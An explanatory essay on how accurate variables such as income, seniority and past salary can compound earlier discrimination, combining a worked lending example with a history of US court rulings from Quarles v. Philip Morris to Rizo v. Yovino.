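# Indirect discrimination through variables shaped by earlier injustice

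## How an accurate variable can carry an earlier wrong

To judge whether applicants can repay a loan, lenders usually ask about income and reject people who earn too little. In the United States, Black workers earn less on average than White workers, partly because employers have hired, paid or promoted people according to race. The same income rule therefore excludes a larger share of Black applicants than White applicants, whatever the lender's attitude to race. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination if the lender cannot adequately justify the rule, and the same applies to employers and insurers. Since the late 1960s, courts, economists and philosophers have argued about what should count as adequate justification when someone else committed the earlier wrong.

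The objection to such a rule holds even when the income on the form is true and predicts repayment well, as it does because people with higher incomes repay more often. Lenders may lawfully ask about income, and the lender may bear no ill will toward anyone. But an employer's discrimination lowered the applicant's income, and a lender who acts on that figure adds a loss of credit to the loss of pay. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls this compounding the injustice and holds that it gives the lender a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it.

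### Terms

A covariate is a variable that a decision-maker uses to judge or predict something about a person, as a lender uses income or an employer uses years of service.

Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in American law) means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means using a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A lender that marks down Black applicants for being Black discriminates directly. If a lender's neutral income rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, it is indirect discrimination only if the lender can't adequately justify it.

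A proxy is a variable used in place of another that is hard to observe or that the law forbids using. Income is a proxy for repayment, since nobody can observe on the day of the application whether a borrower will repay. It is harder to say whether income is also a proxy for race, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out several competing accounts. On one account, a neutral trait is a proxy for race only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with race. Income is not a proxy for race in this sense, because richer people tend to repay more often than poorer people of the same race. On another account, a trait is a proxy for race when earlier injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. Income may well be a proxy in this sense, and so may a ZIP code in a city with a history of housing segregation. A ban on proxies for race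 would allow the income rule under the first account but might forbid it under the second.

A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. If a lender gives many applicants a 90% chance of repayment, about 90% of the Black applicants among them should repay, and about 90% of the White applicants. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only proposed statistical test that fairness requires, because without it the same score would count as different evidence for different groups. But a lender whose scores are calibrated can still pass on the effects of an earlier wrong.

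### False records and true ones

Injustice can affect a lender's or employer's data in two ways, and most public complaints about "biased data" concern only one. Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, distinguishes injustice that makes the data false from injustice that changes people's lives, which the data then describe correctly.

Performance reviews are an example of a variable that injustice can make inaccurate. Suppose a firm's managers rate women below men who do equally good work. If the firm builds a hiring program on those reviews, the program will mark down women who would have done the job well. Arrest records can mislead in a similar way. Police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, so estimating crime from arrests overstates the difference between neighbourhoods. In both cases a better measurement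 would make the forecast both more accurate and fairer. That is why some scholars would count only arrests for violent crime, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uneven policing is thought to distort the numbers less.

Suppose that employers discriminate, and Black workers end up in low-wage jobs as a result. Their pay slips are still correct. Or suppose that officials underfund schools in poor districts, and pupils leave less ready for work. An accurate test will show that they are less ready. An auditor would find no errors in either set of data. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a summary of a 2020 talk by Hellman, concludes that computer scientists who make predictions more accurate are not working on this problem. Hellman expects data errors to shrink as people collect data more carefully, which would leave accurate records as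 the larger part of the remaining problem.

Whether a record is accurate also depends on its use. An arrest record is accurate as a list of arrests but misleading as a count of crimes. A salary of $40,000 correctly measures the money a borrower has for repaying a loan, but it understates her skill if her employer underpaid her. An employer who treats her past pay as a sign of ability therefore makes a mistake about her, while a lender who treats it as a sign that she may struggle with the instalments does not. The lender's use of her pay is harder to challenge because it involves no such mistake.

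### The earnings gap in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, the median Black full-time worker in the United States earned $1,012 a week, about 80 percent of the White median of $1,261, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The gap was wider among men ($1,040 against $1,394) than among women ($994 against $1,137). The gap in household income was also wider. In 2025, the Census Bureau's median was $59,980 for Black households, about 65 percent of the $91,930 median for White households (Contreras, 2026, *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*). The household figures include people who work part-time or not at all, and a household may have two earners or none.

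These raw gaps do not measure how much employers discriminate, because Black and White workers also differ on average in schooling, occupation and region, and an unbiased employer would pay some of them differently on those grounds. The gap that remains after adjusting for these differences does not measure discrimination either, because earlier discrimination may have produced some of the differences.

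Estimates of unequal pay depend heavily on what the researcher holds constant. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the average hourly wage gap for 2019 at 26.5%, of which 14.9 points remained after it allowed for education, experience and region. The Cleveland Fed's *Changes in Wage Gaps over Forty Years in the United States* (2026), by the economist Vittoria Dicandia, also allowed for occupation, industry and hours. It found that in almost all years between 1980 and 2022, differences in workers' characteristics accounted for more of the gap than unequal pay for the same characteristics, though unequal pay remained significant for every group. For Black men, occupation mattered most, including their small numbers in the best-paid jobs. But if employers kept Black men out of management, holding occupation constant makes the result look like a difference between workers.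 Thompson (2026), in *Human Capital and Racial Inequality in the US Labor Market*, reviews studies that allow for schooling and test scores and also warns that their results need careful interpretation. Audit studies provide more direct evidence. In these, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Bayer and two co-authors cover them in *Racial Inequality in the Labor Market*.

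None of this gives a lender a single percentage by which to correct an applicant's income. The argument requires only that a real part of the gap comes from wrongful treatment. An invented case in which the whole gap does shows the mechanism without the statistical uncertainty.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 1,000 loan applicants have exactly the same skills. If employers paid everyone fairly, each group would have 200 people on $40,000 a year, 300 on $50,000, 300 on $60,000 and 200 on $80,000. Employers pay Group A fairly but pay Group B 20% less for the same work. The lender approves anyone with an income of $45,000 or more. Repayment depends only on actual income, and 95% of borrowers above the line repay, compared with 80% of those below it.

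| Applicants in each group | Group A's income | Group B's income | Decision for A | Decision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $40,000 | $32,000 | refuse | refuse |
| 300 | $50,000 | $40,000 | approve | refuse |
| 300 | $60,000 | $48,000 | approve | approve |
| 200 | $80,000 | $64,000 | approve | approve |

The lender approves 800 people in group A and 500 in group B. It refuses the lowest-paid 200 in each group. The other 300 people it refuses in group B are all in the second row, where people do work worth $50,000 but are paid $40,000. If group B were paid the fair rate, the lender would approve these 300 without changing its rule, so the pay gap alone causes the extra refusals.

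The score is equally well calibrated for both groups. Above the line, 760 of 800 people in group A and 475 of 500 in group B repay, which is 95% in each group. Below it, 160 of 200 in group A and 400 of 500 in group B would repay, which is 80% in each. Knowing an applicant's group would not help the lender, because an applicant on $40,000 has the same chance of repaying in either group. That applicant also gets the same answer in either group, so the lender is not discriminating directly or making a mistake.

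Among people who would repay, however, the lender refuses a much larger share of Group B than of Group A. It refuses 160 of the 920 such people in Group A, or 17%, and 400 of the 875 in Group B, or 46%. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that when two groups repay at different overall rates (here 92% and 87.5%), an imperfect score cannot, except in very unusual circumstances, be calibrated and also make errors at the same rate in both groups.

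If the lender corrected for the pay gap by treating each applicant in group B as though she earned what she should, it would approve 800 people in each group. But only 715 of group B's 800 would repay, about 89%, against 95% in group A. If the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on one that fails, it makes an average of $450 on each loan above the line and loses an average of $1,200 on each loan below it. Approving the 300 applicants in group B who fall below the line would cost it $360,000. Had employers paid those 300 people fairly, the same loans would have earned it $135,000. The employers' discrimination has given the lender a good business reason to refuse them.

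Changing the variable does not obviously help either. Hellman imagines a lender that, out of concern for Black applicants, stops using salary and turns to credit history, health and marital status. But a man whom employers rejected because of his race may have fallen behind on his bills as a result. The stress of discrimination can damage health, and men on low pay are less likely to marry. In the worked example, repayment depends only on income, so another variable can match income's forecast only if it puts the same 300 people on the wrong side of the line.

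The example is artificial in one respect that deserves a warning. With a pay gap of 10% the people in the second row would earn exactly $45,000, and the lender would approve every one; at 11% it would refuse all 300. Real incomes do not come in four lumps, so a real disparity would grow more smoothly. It would still depend on how many people earn a little more or less than the cut-off, as well as on the size of the pay gap, and a modest gap in wages can become a large gap in approvals. Here a 20% cut in pay leads to 37.5% fewer loans. (Statisticians and economists have since worked out ways to divide such a disparity into the part that runs through earlier injustice and the part that does not.)

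### From a refused loan to a gap in wealth

Suppose the loans are for houses, and a buyer who repays is $50,000 richer after ten years than a tenant on the same pay. Of the 300 people in group B whom the lender refused because of the pay gap, 240 would have repaid even on their reduced incomes. Together these 240 miss out on $12 million, an average of $12,000 for every member of group B. Each of the 240 also already loses $10,000 a year in wages. The other 60 would have defaulted, so the loan might have left them worse off than the refusal did.

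A second lender then asks about savings and property. The applicant's answers are again accurate, but they now reflect the first refusal as well as her low pay, and she also lacks the record of steady repayments that a mortgage would have given her. Applying elsewhere first would not have helped much if every lender asked about income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related argument by Kathleen Creel and Hellman, who hold that an arbitrary refusal by one lender is of little moral concern until other lenders repeat it and the applicant can borrow nowhere. An income rule is not arbitrary, but it is much more common among lenders than any quirk of a particular program.

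Low pay also makes it harder to save a deposit. Virginia State University's *The Economic State of Black Men and Boys in the United States* gives a median balance of $2,200 in the transaction accounts of households with a Black householder.

The effects may reach the next generation. *The racial earnings gap persists* (McKay, 2026) describes research by the economists David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi, who found that parents' income explains about half of the gap in earnings between Black and White workers. The incomes of a child's neighbours also matter, apparently in part because some neighbourhoods offer more contacts who can help with a first job. These statistical associations do not prove that a refused mortgage lowers a child's pay. But a family that cannot borrow has less choice about where it lives, and its children may start work with fewer of those contacts. If one of them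 later applies for a loan, the lender may see an accurate income that is lower partly because the parents were refused a mortgage.

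## 1968 to 1979: American courts and the present effects of past discrimination

American judges first met this problem in cases about seniority in factories. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers and unions to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect for large employers on July 2, 1965. Companies that had kept Black and White workers in separate jobs began to open all jobs to both, but many went on promoting by seniority. Their seniority dates were correct and the rule was the same for everyone, but White workers still came first because the rule counted years in jobs that the company had closed to Black workers.

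### Seniority in a cigarette factory and a paper mill

An early challenge to such a system was *Quarles v. Philip Morris, Incorporated* (1968), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia about the company's tobacco plants in Richmond. Until 1955 the company, with minor exceptions, hired only Black workers to prepare tobacco in its prefabrication department and only White workers to make and pack cigarettes in its fabrication department. By the time of the trial, a labourer in prefabrication earned $2.22 an hour, while a beginner in fabrication earned $2.30 and could become a machine operator at $2.55. The court found that the company had stopped discriminating in its hiring on January 1, 1966. But each department ranked its workers by the date they joined it, and this seniority generally counted towards promotions, day shifts and protection from layoffs.

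Judge John Butzner traced the effect on a Black man with ten years in prefabrication. In 1957 the company would have kept him out of fabrication because of his race, but a White man hired a year later could start there. By 1968 the Black worker could compete with his colleagues, by length of service, for the four transfers the union contract allowed every six months. Otherwise he could move as a beginner and lose his ten years of seniority, which put him behind White workers hired long after him. The plaintiff, Douglas Quarles, had worked at Philip Morris for nine years and wanted a job driving a truck at $2.58 an hour. Butzner found that the only qualifications for that job were "being white", the ability to drive and seniority in the warehouse department.

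Philip Morris and the union replied that the Act did not cover the present consequences of discrimination that had ended. Section 703(h) also lets an employer treat workers differently under a "bona fide" seniority system, provided that the differences do not result from an intention to discriminate. Butzner held that a departmental seniority list originating in segregated hiring was not bona fide, and that its differences resulted from the intention to discriminate behind the old hiring policy. Senators had promised during the debates that the Act would not affect seniority, but nearly all were speaking of length of service with the employer, and by that measure many Black workers ranked ahead of white workers. Butzner concluded that Congress had not meant to "freeze an entire generation" of Black employees into the old pattern.

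The court ordered Philip Morris to open vacancies in the better departments to the Black workers it had hired into prefabrication before 1966, and to count their seniority from the day they joined the company. No White worker had to leave a job, bidders still had to be able to do the work, and the departments remained. Butzner called the White workers' places in the queue "expectancies" under a union contract that could change, not vested rights.

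The order did not extend to supervisors, of whom 7 were Black and 243 White. Past discrimination had left many Black workers unqualified for those jobs, and Butzner held that the company did not have to promote them to correct the imbalance. This early ruling therefore remedied the effects of past discrimination on workers' seniority but not on their skills.

The argument reached an appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, in *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States* (1969). Crown Zellerbach's paper mill at Bogalusa, Louisiana, employed about 950 White workers and 250 Black workers. It organised jobs in ladders, on which experience in one job usually trained a worker for the next, and until May 1964 it reserved some ladders for each race. With very few exceptions, the worst White job paid more than the best Black one. In January 1966 the company merged the ladders by rate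 of pay, which nearly always meant placing the Black ladders below the White ones. Each promotion went to the bidder who had worked longest in the job just below the vacancy. A Black worker with twenty years at the mill might have no time in a formerly White job, because the company had kept him out of those jobs.

Suppose the mill hired a Black worker in January 1962 and a White worker in January 1963. The White worker reached a certain job in January 1964, and the Black worker reached it in January 1967. In January 1968 both bid for the next job up.

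| Measure of seniority | Black worker | White worker | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the job below the vacancy | 1 | 4 | White worker |
| Years in that job plus years at the mill | 7 | 9 | White worker |
| Years at the mill | 6 | 5 | Black worker |

The middle row is a compromise that the federal contracts office pressed on the company in 1967, even though another agency had earlier approved the rule in the top row. The company accepted the compromise, and the White union local voted to strike over it. The Justice Department sued to stop the strike, then asked the court to order mill seniority alone. The trial judge ordered mill seniority whenever the bidders included a Black worker hired before January 16, 1966. Workers still had to climb the ladder job by job, and the company could still refuse anyone who lacked the ability.

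Judge John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the opinion upholding the order, weighed it against two alternatives. The company and the White local argued that ending open discrimination was enough. At the other extreme, the court could have removed White workers from jobs that Black workers would have held but for discrimination. Wisdom preferred the "rightful place" theory, a phrase from a note in the *Harvard Law Review*. White workers kept their jobs, but the company could not hold past segregation against anyone when it filled new vacancies. Under the company's rule, he wrote, a Black worker from the segregated years who bid against a White one "suffers anew for his employer's previous bias". Hellman has since used that reasoning to argue for a general moral duty.

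Wisdom thought some present effects of past discrimination were legal. Segregated schools had denied some Black pupils skills that White pupils learned, but an employer could still require secretaries to know how to type, because the job can't be done without it. He contrasted this with a White union's rule, recently struck down by the same court, that admitted only members' sons and close relatives. Growing up in a craftsman's home may help a trainee, but it isn't essential. The typing requirement was therefore a business necessity, while the union's rule was not. Job seniority at Bogalusa was not a business necessity either, since even the defendants' chief expert testified that other safe and efficient systems existed.

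The ruling also gave credit only for years that Black workers had spent at the mill. Someone the company had rejected because of race and later hired could not claim the years in between, partly because nobody could know whether he would have stayed. Wisdom stated the rule for an employer or union that had itself discriminated, so it did not settle what a lender should do about somebody else's wrong.

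### Segregated schools, a literacy test and a diploma

In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a voter literacy test, which measured a real ability. North Carolina required voters to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution, and Gaston County's registrars had applicants copy one of three sentences. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests wherever fewer than half of the adults had registered or voted in 1964. To reinstate its test, a county had to prove that for five years the test had not been used with the purpose or effect of denying the vote because of race.

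The government replied with the history of the county's schools. Between 1908 and 1929, when about 45% of the county's voting-age residents were growing up, Black teachers earned between a fifth and a half of what White teachers earned. In 1919, 98% of the White teachers and 5% of the Black teachers qualified for regular state certificates. As late as 1948–49, school property per Black pupil was worth about a third as much as school property per White pupil. Some Black residents had tried to register and failed the test, and others stayed away because they knew they would fail.

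Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that the county had run its 1962 registration fairly and had begun to equalise its schools. Equal schools would prepare Black children to meet the standard, he wrote, but would do nothing for their parents. "Impartial" use of the test would only "perpetuate these inequities in a different form". Even if a man really could not copy the test sentence, the county could not refuse him the vote for that reason, because it had given him a bad school.

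Harlan left open what would happen if government bore no responsibility for the gap in education. In his view, though, it made no legal difference if some voters had attended segregated and unequal schools in another county or state. The only dissenter, Justice Hugo Black, repeated constitutional objections to the Voting Rights Act that he had set out in an earlier case.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) connected schooling with employment. Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before July 1965 the company put Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best job paid less than the worst job in the other four departments. In 1955 it began requiring a high-school diploma for those four departments, though not for White employees already there. In 1965 it stopped restricting Black workers to Labor but extended the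 diploma rule to anyone who wanted to leave that department. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees, and it soon let existing employees pass two tests in place of the diploma. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of all graduates.

According to the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another employer's case, 58% of White candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two used at Dan River. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in the diploma and test rules, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

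Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, traced the gap in results to segregated schools and cited *Gaston County*. He held that an employer may not keep even well-meant neutral practices if they "operate to 'freeze' the status quo of prior discriminatory employment practices". But the Court decided the case under a different rule, which makes a practice illegal if it excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power had adopted its requirements without studying that relation. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma requirement did their jobs well and were promoted in proportion to their numbers.

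Under this rule the employer's justification matters more than the history. Burger wrote that the Act did not command an employer to hire anyone simply because of past discrimination, and that Congress had made job qualifications "the controlling factor". A test that predicted performance would probably have been upheld, even if Black applicants scored badly because the state had given them bad schools. Wisdom had drawn the same line in his example of the typists. *Griggs* became the foundation of American disparate impact law, and courts and Congress have continued to dispute who must prove business necessity and what counts as proof.

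### Test 21

*Gaston County* and *Griggs* applied statutes that covered effects as well as motives. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the Constitution does too. Police recruits in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a federal civil-service test of vocabulary and reading. Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of White applicants. The rejected applicants did not allege that anyone had meant to exclude them. An appeals court applied the *Griggs* rule and held the test unconstitutional because the police had not shown that it measured job performance.

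The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White held that a government act violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. Unequal effects can be evidence of such a purpose, sometimes very strong evidence. But in this case the police had worked to recruit Black officers, and 44% of new recruits since August 1969 were Black.

White also argued that a Black applicant who fails the test can no more claim unequal treatment than a White applicant who fails it, which is a view about what equality requires. He warned that a constitutional ban on unequal effects might upset a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws, because many of them weigh more heavily on the poor and therefore on the average Black citizen. He wrote that any extension of the ban beyond existing statutes should come from legislatures. That is a view about the job of judges, and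 someone could accept it and still think the test unfair.

Comparing two applicants who fail leaves out why they failed. Justice White cited *Bolling v. Sharpe*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools in Washington, but only to show that equal protection binds the federal government. An applicant aged 28 in 1970 who had grown up in the city would have started school under segregation. In *Gaston County*, the Court had relied on that kind of history to distinguish a Black adult who failed a reading test from a White adult who failed it. Justice White's opinion does not legally conflict with *Gaston County*, because the Voting Rights Act refers to a test's "effect" and the Fifth Amendment does not.

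Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented on whether the test was job-related. Test 21 predicted marks in the training course, but Brennan did not accept that this showed anything about police work. He did not address the constitutional question.

### Truck drivers and a flight attendant

On May 31, 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about seniority. One of them, *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States*, concerned T.I.M.E.-D.C., a national trucking company that had reserved long-distance driving almost entirely for White men. In 1971, 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or had Spanish surnames. Other Black and Hispanic employees drove locally or serviced trucks, for lower pay. Anyone who moved from those jobs to long-distance driving lost the seniority that counted in competition with other drivers and started at the bottom of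 the list. The Fifth Circuit followed its own reasoning in *Local 189* and let more than 300 employees bid for the long-distance jobs counting all their years at the company.

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for seven justices, agreed that the company had discriminated. He conceded that, without section 703(h), the seniority system "would seem to fall under the Griggs rationale", words the Court repeated in *American Tobacco Co. v. Patterson* (1982). But he held that section 703(h) protected the system. Stewart read the Senate debates as showing that Congress knew some White workers owed their seniority to earlier discrimination and chose to let them keep it. He considered the system bona fide because it applied to all races, most of the employees it held back were White, and nobody had set it up or kept it in order to discriminate. Butzner had treated segregated hiring as enough to taint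 a departmental seniority list, but after *Teamsters* there had to be an intention to discriminate behind the seniority system itself.

Relief now depended on when the discrimination happened. If the company had refused a man a long-distance job because of his race after Title VII took effect, a court could give him seniority back to the date of the refusal, but he got no relief for a refusal even a month before the Act took effect.

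In a partial dissent in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States*, joined by Brennan, Marshall defended the older cases. He argued that section 703(h) was an exception to a broad ban on discrimination, so courts should protect a seniority system that perpetuates discrimination only if it falls "plainly and unmistakably" within the exception. Six appeals courts had taken the *Quarles* view in more than thirty cases without a dissenting judge. Marshall also argued that Congress had endorsed that view when it amended Title VII in 1972. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the majority's reading to seniority systems that employers had adopted after the Act.

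In *United Air Lines v. Evans*, the earlier wrong took place after Title VII took effect. Carolyn Evans became a flight attendant in 1966 and had to resign in 1968 when she married, because United did not employ married women as flight attendants. Another woman's lawsuit later established that the rule was illegal, but Evans had not filed a charge within the 90 days that the Act then allowed. United rehired her in 1972 as a new employee. Everyone it had hired during her four years away had more seniority than she did, and she asked for credit for her earlier service.

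Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the seniority system gave present effect to a past act of discrimination. But because Evans had missed the deadline, United could treat that act as lawful. He called it "merely an unfortunate event in history which has no present legal consequences". The system treated her as it would have treated a man who left and came back. Marshall, again joined by Brennan, replied that United was awarding its best jobs for unbroken service, which it had unlawfully prevented married women from accumulating. His argument was very close to Wisdom's account of the paper mill.

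### A preference for veterans

*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state rule that disadvantaged women largely because of earlier federal discrimination. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil-service examination above every non-veteran. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because federal law and military policy had long restricted women's service, including through a 2% cap on their share of the forces that lasted until 1967. Helen Feeney, a state employee who had never served, won the second-highest mark in a 1971 examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she ranked behind twelve male veterans in another examination, although eleven of them had lower marks. Title VII exempts veterans' preferences, so Feeney had to rely on the Constitution.

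Stewart, again for seven justices, held that a legislature has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts "because of" a law's harmful effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it, so knowing about the effect is not enough. The law also disadvantaged the many men who were not veterans. Feeney's lawyers answered that the preference could not be neutral when it rewarded a status that the federal government had largely closed to women. Stewart replied that Massachusetts had not set out to bring the military's rules into its own hiring, and that "the history of discrimination against women in the military is not on trial". He added that Feeney herself accepted that a smaller preference could be valid, although it would reward the same status.

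Marshall dissented, joined by Brennan. He argued that the legislators must have foreseen the effect, and that when a law shuts out women so predictably, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in it. For years Massachusetts had not applied the preference to jobs that called especially for women. This exemption left women a share of the lower-paid clerical posts, and Marshall thought it showed that legislators had considered sex all along.

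### Moral reasons and legal ones

Much of the reasoning behind these limits concerns the powers of courts rather than what an employer morally owes. Section 703(h), the starting date of Title VII and the deadline for filing a charge all restrict what a court may order. The truck drivers and Evans may still have had a fair claim to the years they lost, and an employer and a union could have agreed to restore them. White's worry in *Davis* that judges would end up rewriting tax and welfare laws is also about the role of courts.

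The interests of other employees carry moral weight. If United moves Evans four years up the seniority list, colleagues who did nothing to her move down. In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court told the trial court to weigh the victims' interests against the expectations of employees "innocent of wrongdoing", even when restoring seniority lost to discrimination after 1965. But this reason for limiting a remedy is weaker when the remedy does not set other people back. A lender that approves one more mortgage does not usually have to refuse another, and an employer that cannot fairly change a worker's rank may still be able to pay her compensation.

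*Feeney* raises a harder moral issue, because Massachusetts could say that Congress and the armed forces had kept women out, and that the state only wished to thank veterans. If people are responsible only for their own wrongs and their own aims, this is a good answer, and a lender who uses income can give it too. Harlan's remark about voters from other counties suggests otherwise, although those counties had belonged to the same general system of segregation as Gaston County. The Court in *Feeney* did not need to settle the moral issue, because what Massachusetts had intended was enough to decide the case under the Constitution.

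### Pregnancy leave and pensions

In 2009 the Court applied the *Teamsters* approach to pensions in *AT&T v. Hulteen*. Before 1979, AT&T companies gave full pension credit for temporary disability leave but only a few weeks' credit for pregnancy leave. In 1976 the Court had held that treating pregnancy differently in a disability plan was not sex discrimination under Title VII. Congress overturned that ruling with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, and AT&T changed its rule for later leaves but did not correct the old records. When the company calculated Noreen Hulteen's pension, her record was about seven months short. Three other women had lost about two to six months each.

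Justice David Souter, writing for seven justices, held that section 703(h) protected the pension plan as a bona fide seniority system. The old rule on leave had been lawful when AT&T applied it, and Souter found no sign that Congress had meant the 1978 Act to apply retroactively. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Stephen Breyer. She thought the Court had been wrong about pregnancy in 1976 and that Congress had meant to protect women from 1979 onwards against any continuation of the old treatment. She considered the smaller pensions such a continuation, which AT&T could have avoided by counting the missing months when each woman retired.

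## 1974 to 2026: Past pay as a reason for present pay

Suppose a man and a woman have the same skills and do the same job, but their employer pays him $50,000 and her $40,000. Both move to a second employer, which offers every recruit 10% more than their old salary. He now earns $55,000 and she earns $44,000. She still gets 80% of his pay, but the gap has grown from $10,000 to $11,000. If they change jobs every five years on the same terms, then after five moves he earns about $80,500 and she earns about $64,400. Over thirty years she earns about $386,000 less than he does, although only the first employer paid her less because she was a woman.

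A recruiter can use an underpaid woman's old salary to estimate her skill, which it understates, or to estimate how little she is likely to accept. It is accurate for the second purpose, since someone earning $40,000 has good reason to take $44,000. An employer who uses it this way is in much the same position as a lender who asks about income.

American courts have dealt with both uses under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires an employer to pay men and women equally for equal work in the same establishment. A worker who shows that she earns less than a man for equal work does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The employer must then prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of output, or "any other factor other than sex". The Act has no business necessity test like the one in disparate impact law, so most of the argument has been about that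 last phrase.

### Market rates at a glassworks

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the second use, paying people what they will accept, in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Before 1925 only women inspected glass at Corning's plants in New York and Pennsylvania, and they worked by day. When the company added a night shift, state law barred women from working at night, so Corning moved men from other jobs. The women earned between 20 and 30 cents an hour. Most of the men came from the blowing room, where the lowest rate was 48 cents, and they demanded more than the women got. Corning paid them 53 cents. In 1944 a union contract added a night premium for everybody, but the company kept the old difference in base pay.

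Corning argued that night work and day work were not equal. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for five justices, pointed out that the company's own job evaluations had always scored them the same. The pay difference had arisen because men would not work for what women were paid. Marshall wrote that it "may be understandable as a matter of economics" that Corning took advantage of this, but the Act had made the difference illegal.

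Corning also argued that it had corrected any violation in 1966 by opening the night shift to women, who took 152 of the next 278 vacancies. Marshall replied that the women who stayed on days still earned the old low rate, and that the company had to raise it. In 1969 Corning set a single rate for new inspectors but let existing night inspectors keep their higher one. If it had raised the women's pay when the Act took effect, they would have kept the higher rate too. The 1969 rule was neutral on paper but carried the earlier violation forward. Three justices dissented.

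Corning had set both wages itself, so the ruling did not settle what happens when a new employer carries over a pay difference that somebody else created.

### Allstate's sales agents

In *Kouba v. Allstate Insurance Company* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the use of past pay to set present pay. Allstate guaranteed each new sales agent a minimum salary based on ability, education, experience and previous salary. Female agents earned less than male agents on average. Lola Kouba, suing for all the female agents, argued that employers should not use any factor that perpetuates past sex discrimination. The trial judge did not go that far. Because so many employers had underpaid women, he presumed that a woman's previous salary reflected her sex unless Allstate made a reasonable effort to find out otherwise. Allstate had not tried to do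 so.

The appeals court rejected both positions. Judge Herbert Choy objected that Congress had meant to let employers reward training and experience, even though women had often been denied the chance to get them. A ban on every factor that carries past discrimination would rule those out too. This is a serious problem for the argument about compounding in general, and courts had faced it before, when Judge Wisdom allowed employers to require typing from people whose schools had never taught it. One answer is that experience usually changes what a worker can do, while a discriminatory pay cut does not change her ability. An employer that wants to know about ability therefore has a reason to consider experience that does not apply to past pay.

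Choy allowed an employer to use past pay for an acceptable business reason if it did so reasonably, and sent the case back for the trial judge to examine Allstate's reasons. The company said that a low guarantee would push agents to earn commission. Choy noted that agents could not earn commission during their 8 to 13 weeks of training, so this could not explain the training salary. Allstate also said that past pay roughly predicts ability. Choy asked whether the company used other predictors as well, whether it gave past pay less weight once an agent had proved herself, and whether it relied on past pay more when the earlier job was similar.

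### A maths consultant in Fresno

The Office of Education in Fresno County, California, set a recruit's pay by adding 5% to their last salary and finding the matching step on its pay scale. It hired Aileen Rizo as a maths consultant in 2009. She had two master's degrees and had taught since 1996, most recently for $50,630 a year. Adding 5% brought that to about $53,160, which was below the bottom of the scale, so the county started her at the lowest step, $62,133. In 2012 she learned that a newly hired man was starting at $79,088. The other consultants were all men and all earned more than she did. The county admitted that the work was equal and gave no reason for the difference except past pay.

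In *Rizo v. Yovino*, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit felt bound by *Kouba* and ruled for the county, so eleven judges reheard the case. In 2018, all eleven agreed that the county should lose, but they disagreed about why. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who wrote the main opinion, held that past salary could not justify unequal pay, either alone or alongside other factors. He reasoned that Congress could not have meant to let employers excuse pay gaps by pointing to the gaps it wanted to end. Judge Paul Watford would have let an employer rely on a past salary that was itself free of discrimination.

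Reinhardt died eleven days before the court published the decision. Without his vote, only five of the ten remaining judges supported his opinion. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court set the ruling aside because federal judges are "appointed for life, not for eternity", and it did not rule on past pay.

In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result again, in an opinion by Judge Morgan Christen. She read the phrase "any *other* factor other than sex" as meaning a factor like the three listed before it. Seniority, merit and output all concern the job, so any other factor must too, and pay for a different job doesn't. She reasoned that the employer has to prove that sex played no part in the pay difference, and that an old salary cannot prove this when employers have underpaid women for so long. She did not presume that any particular woman's old salary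 was too low.

Christen also said that employers may still discuss past pay and use it to make an offer, but cannot use it afterwards to defend unequal pay. Judge Margaret McKeown, who agreed with the result, thought this distinction would not work in practice, because an employer that cannot defend an offer will be afraid to make it. She argued that past pay can be evidence of success, as it is for a stockbroker who earns half his salary in bonuses or a manager with five years of raises for outstanding work. She also thought women with good salaries would lose something to bargain with.

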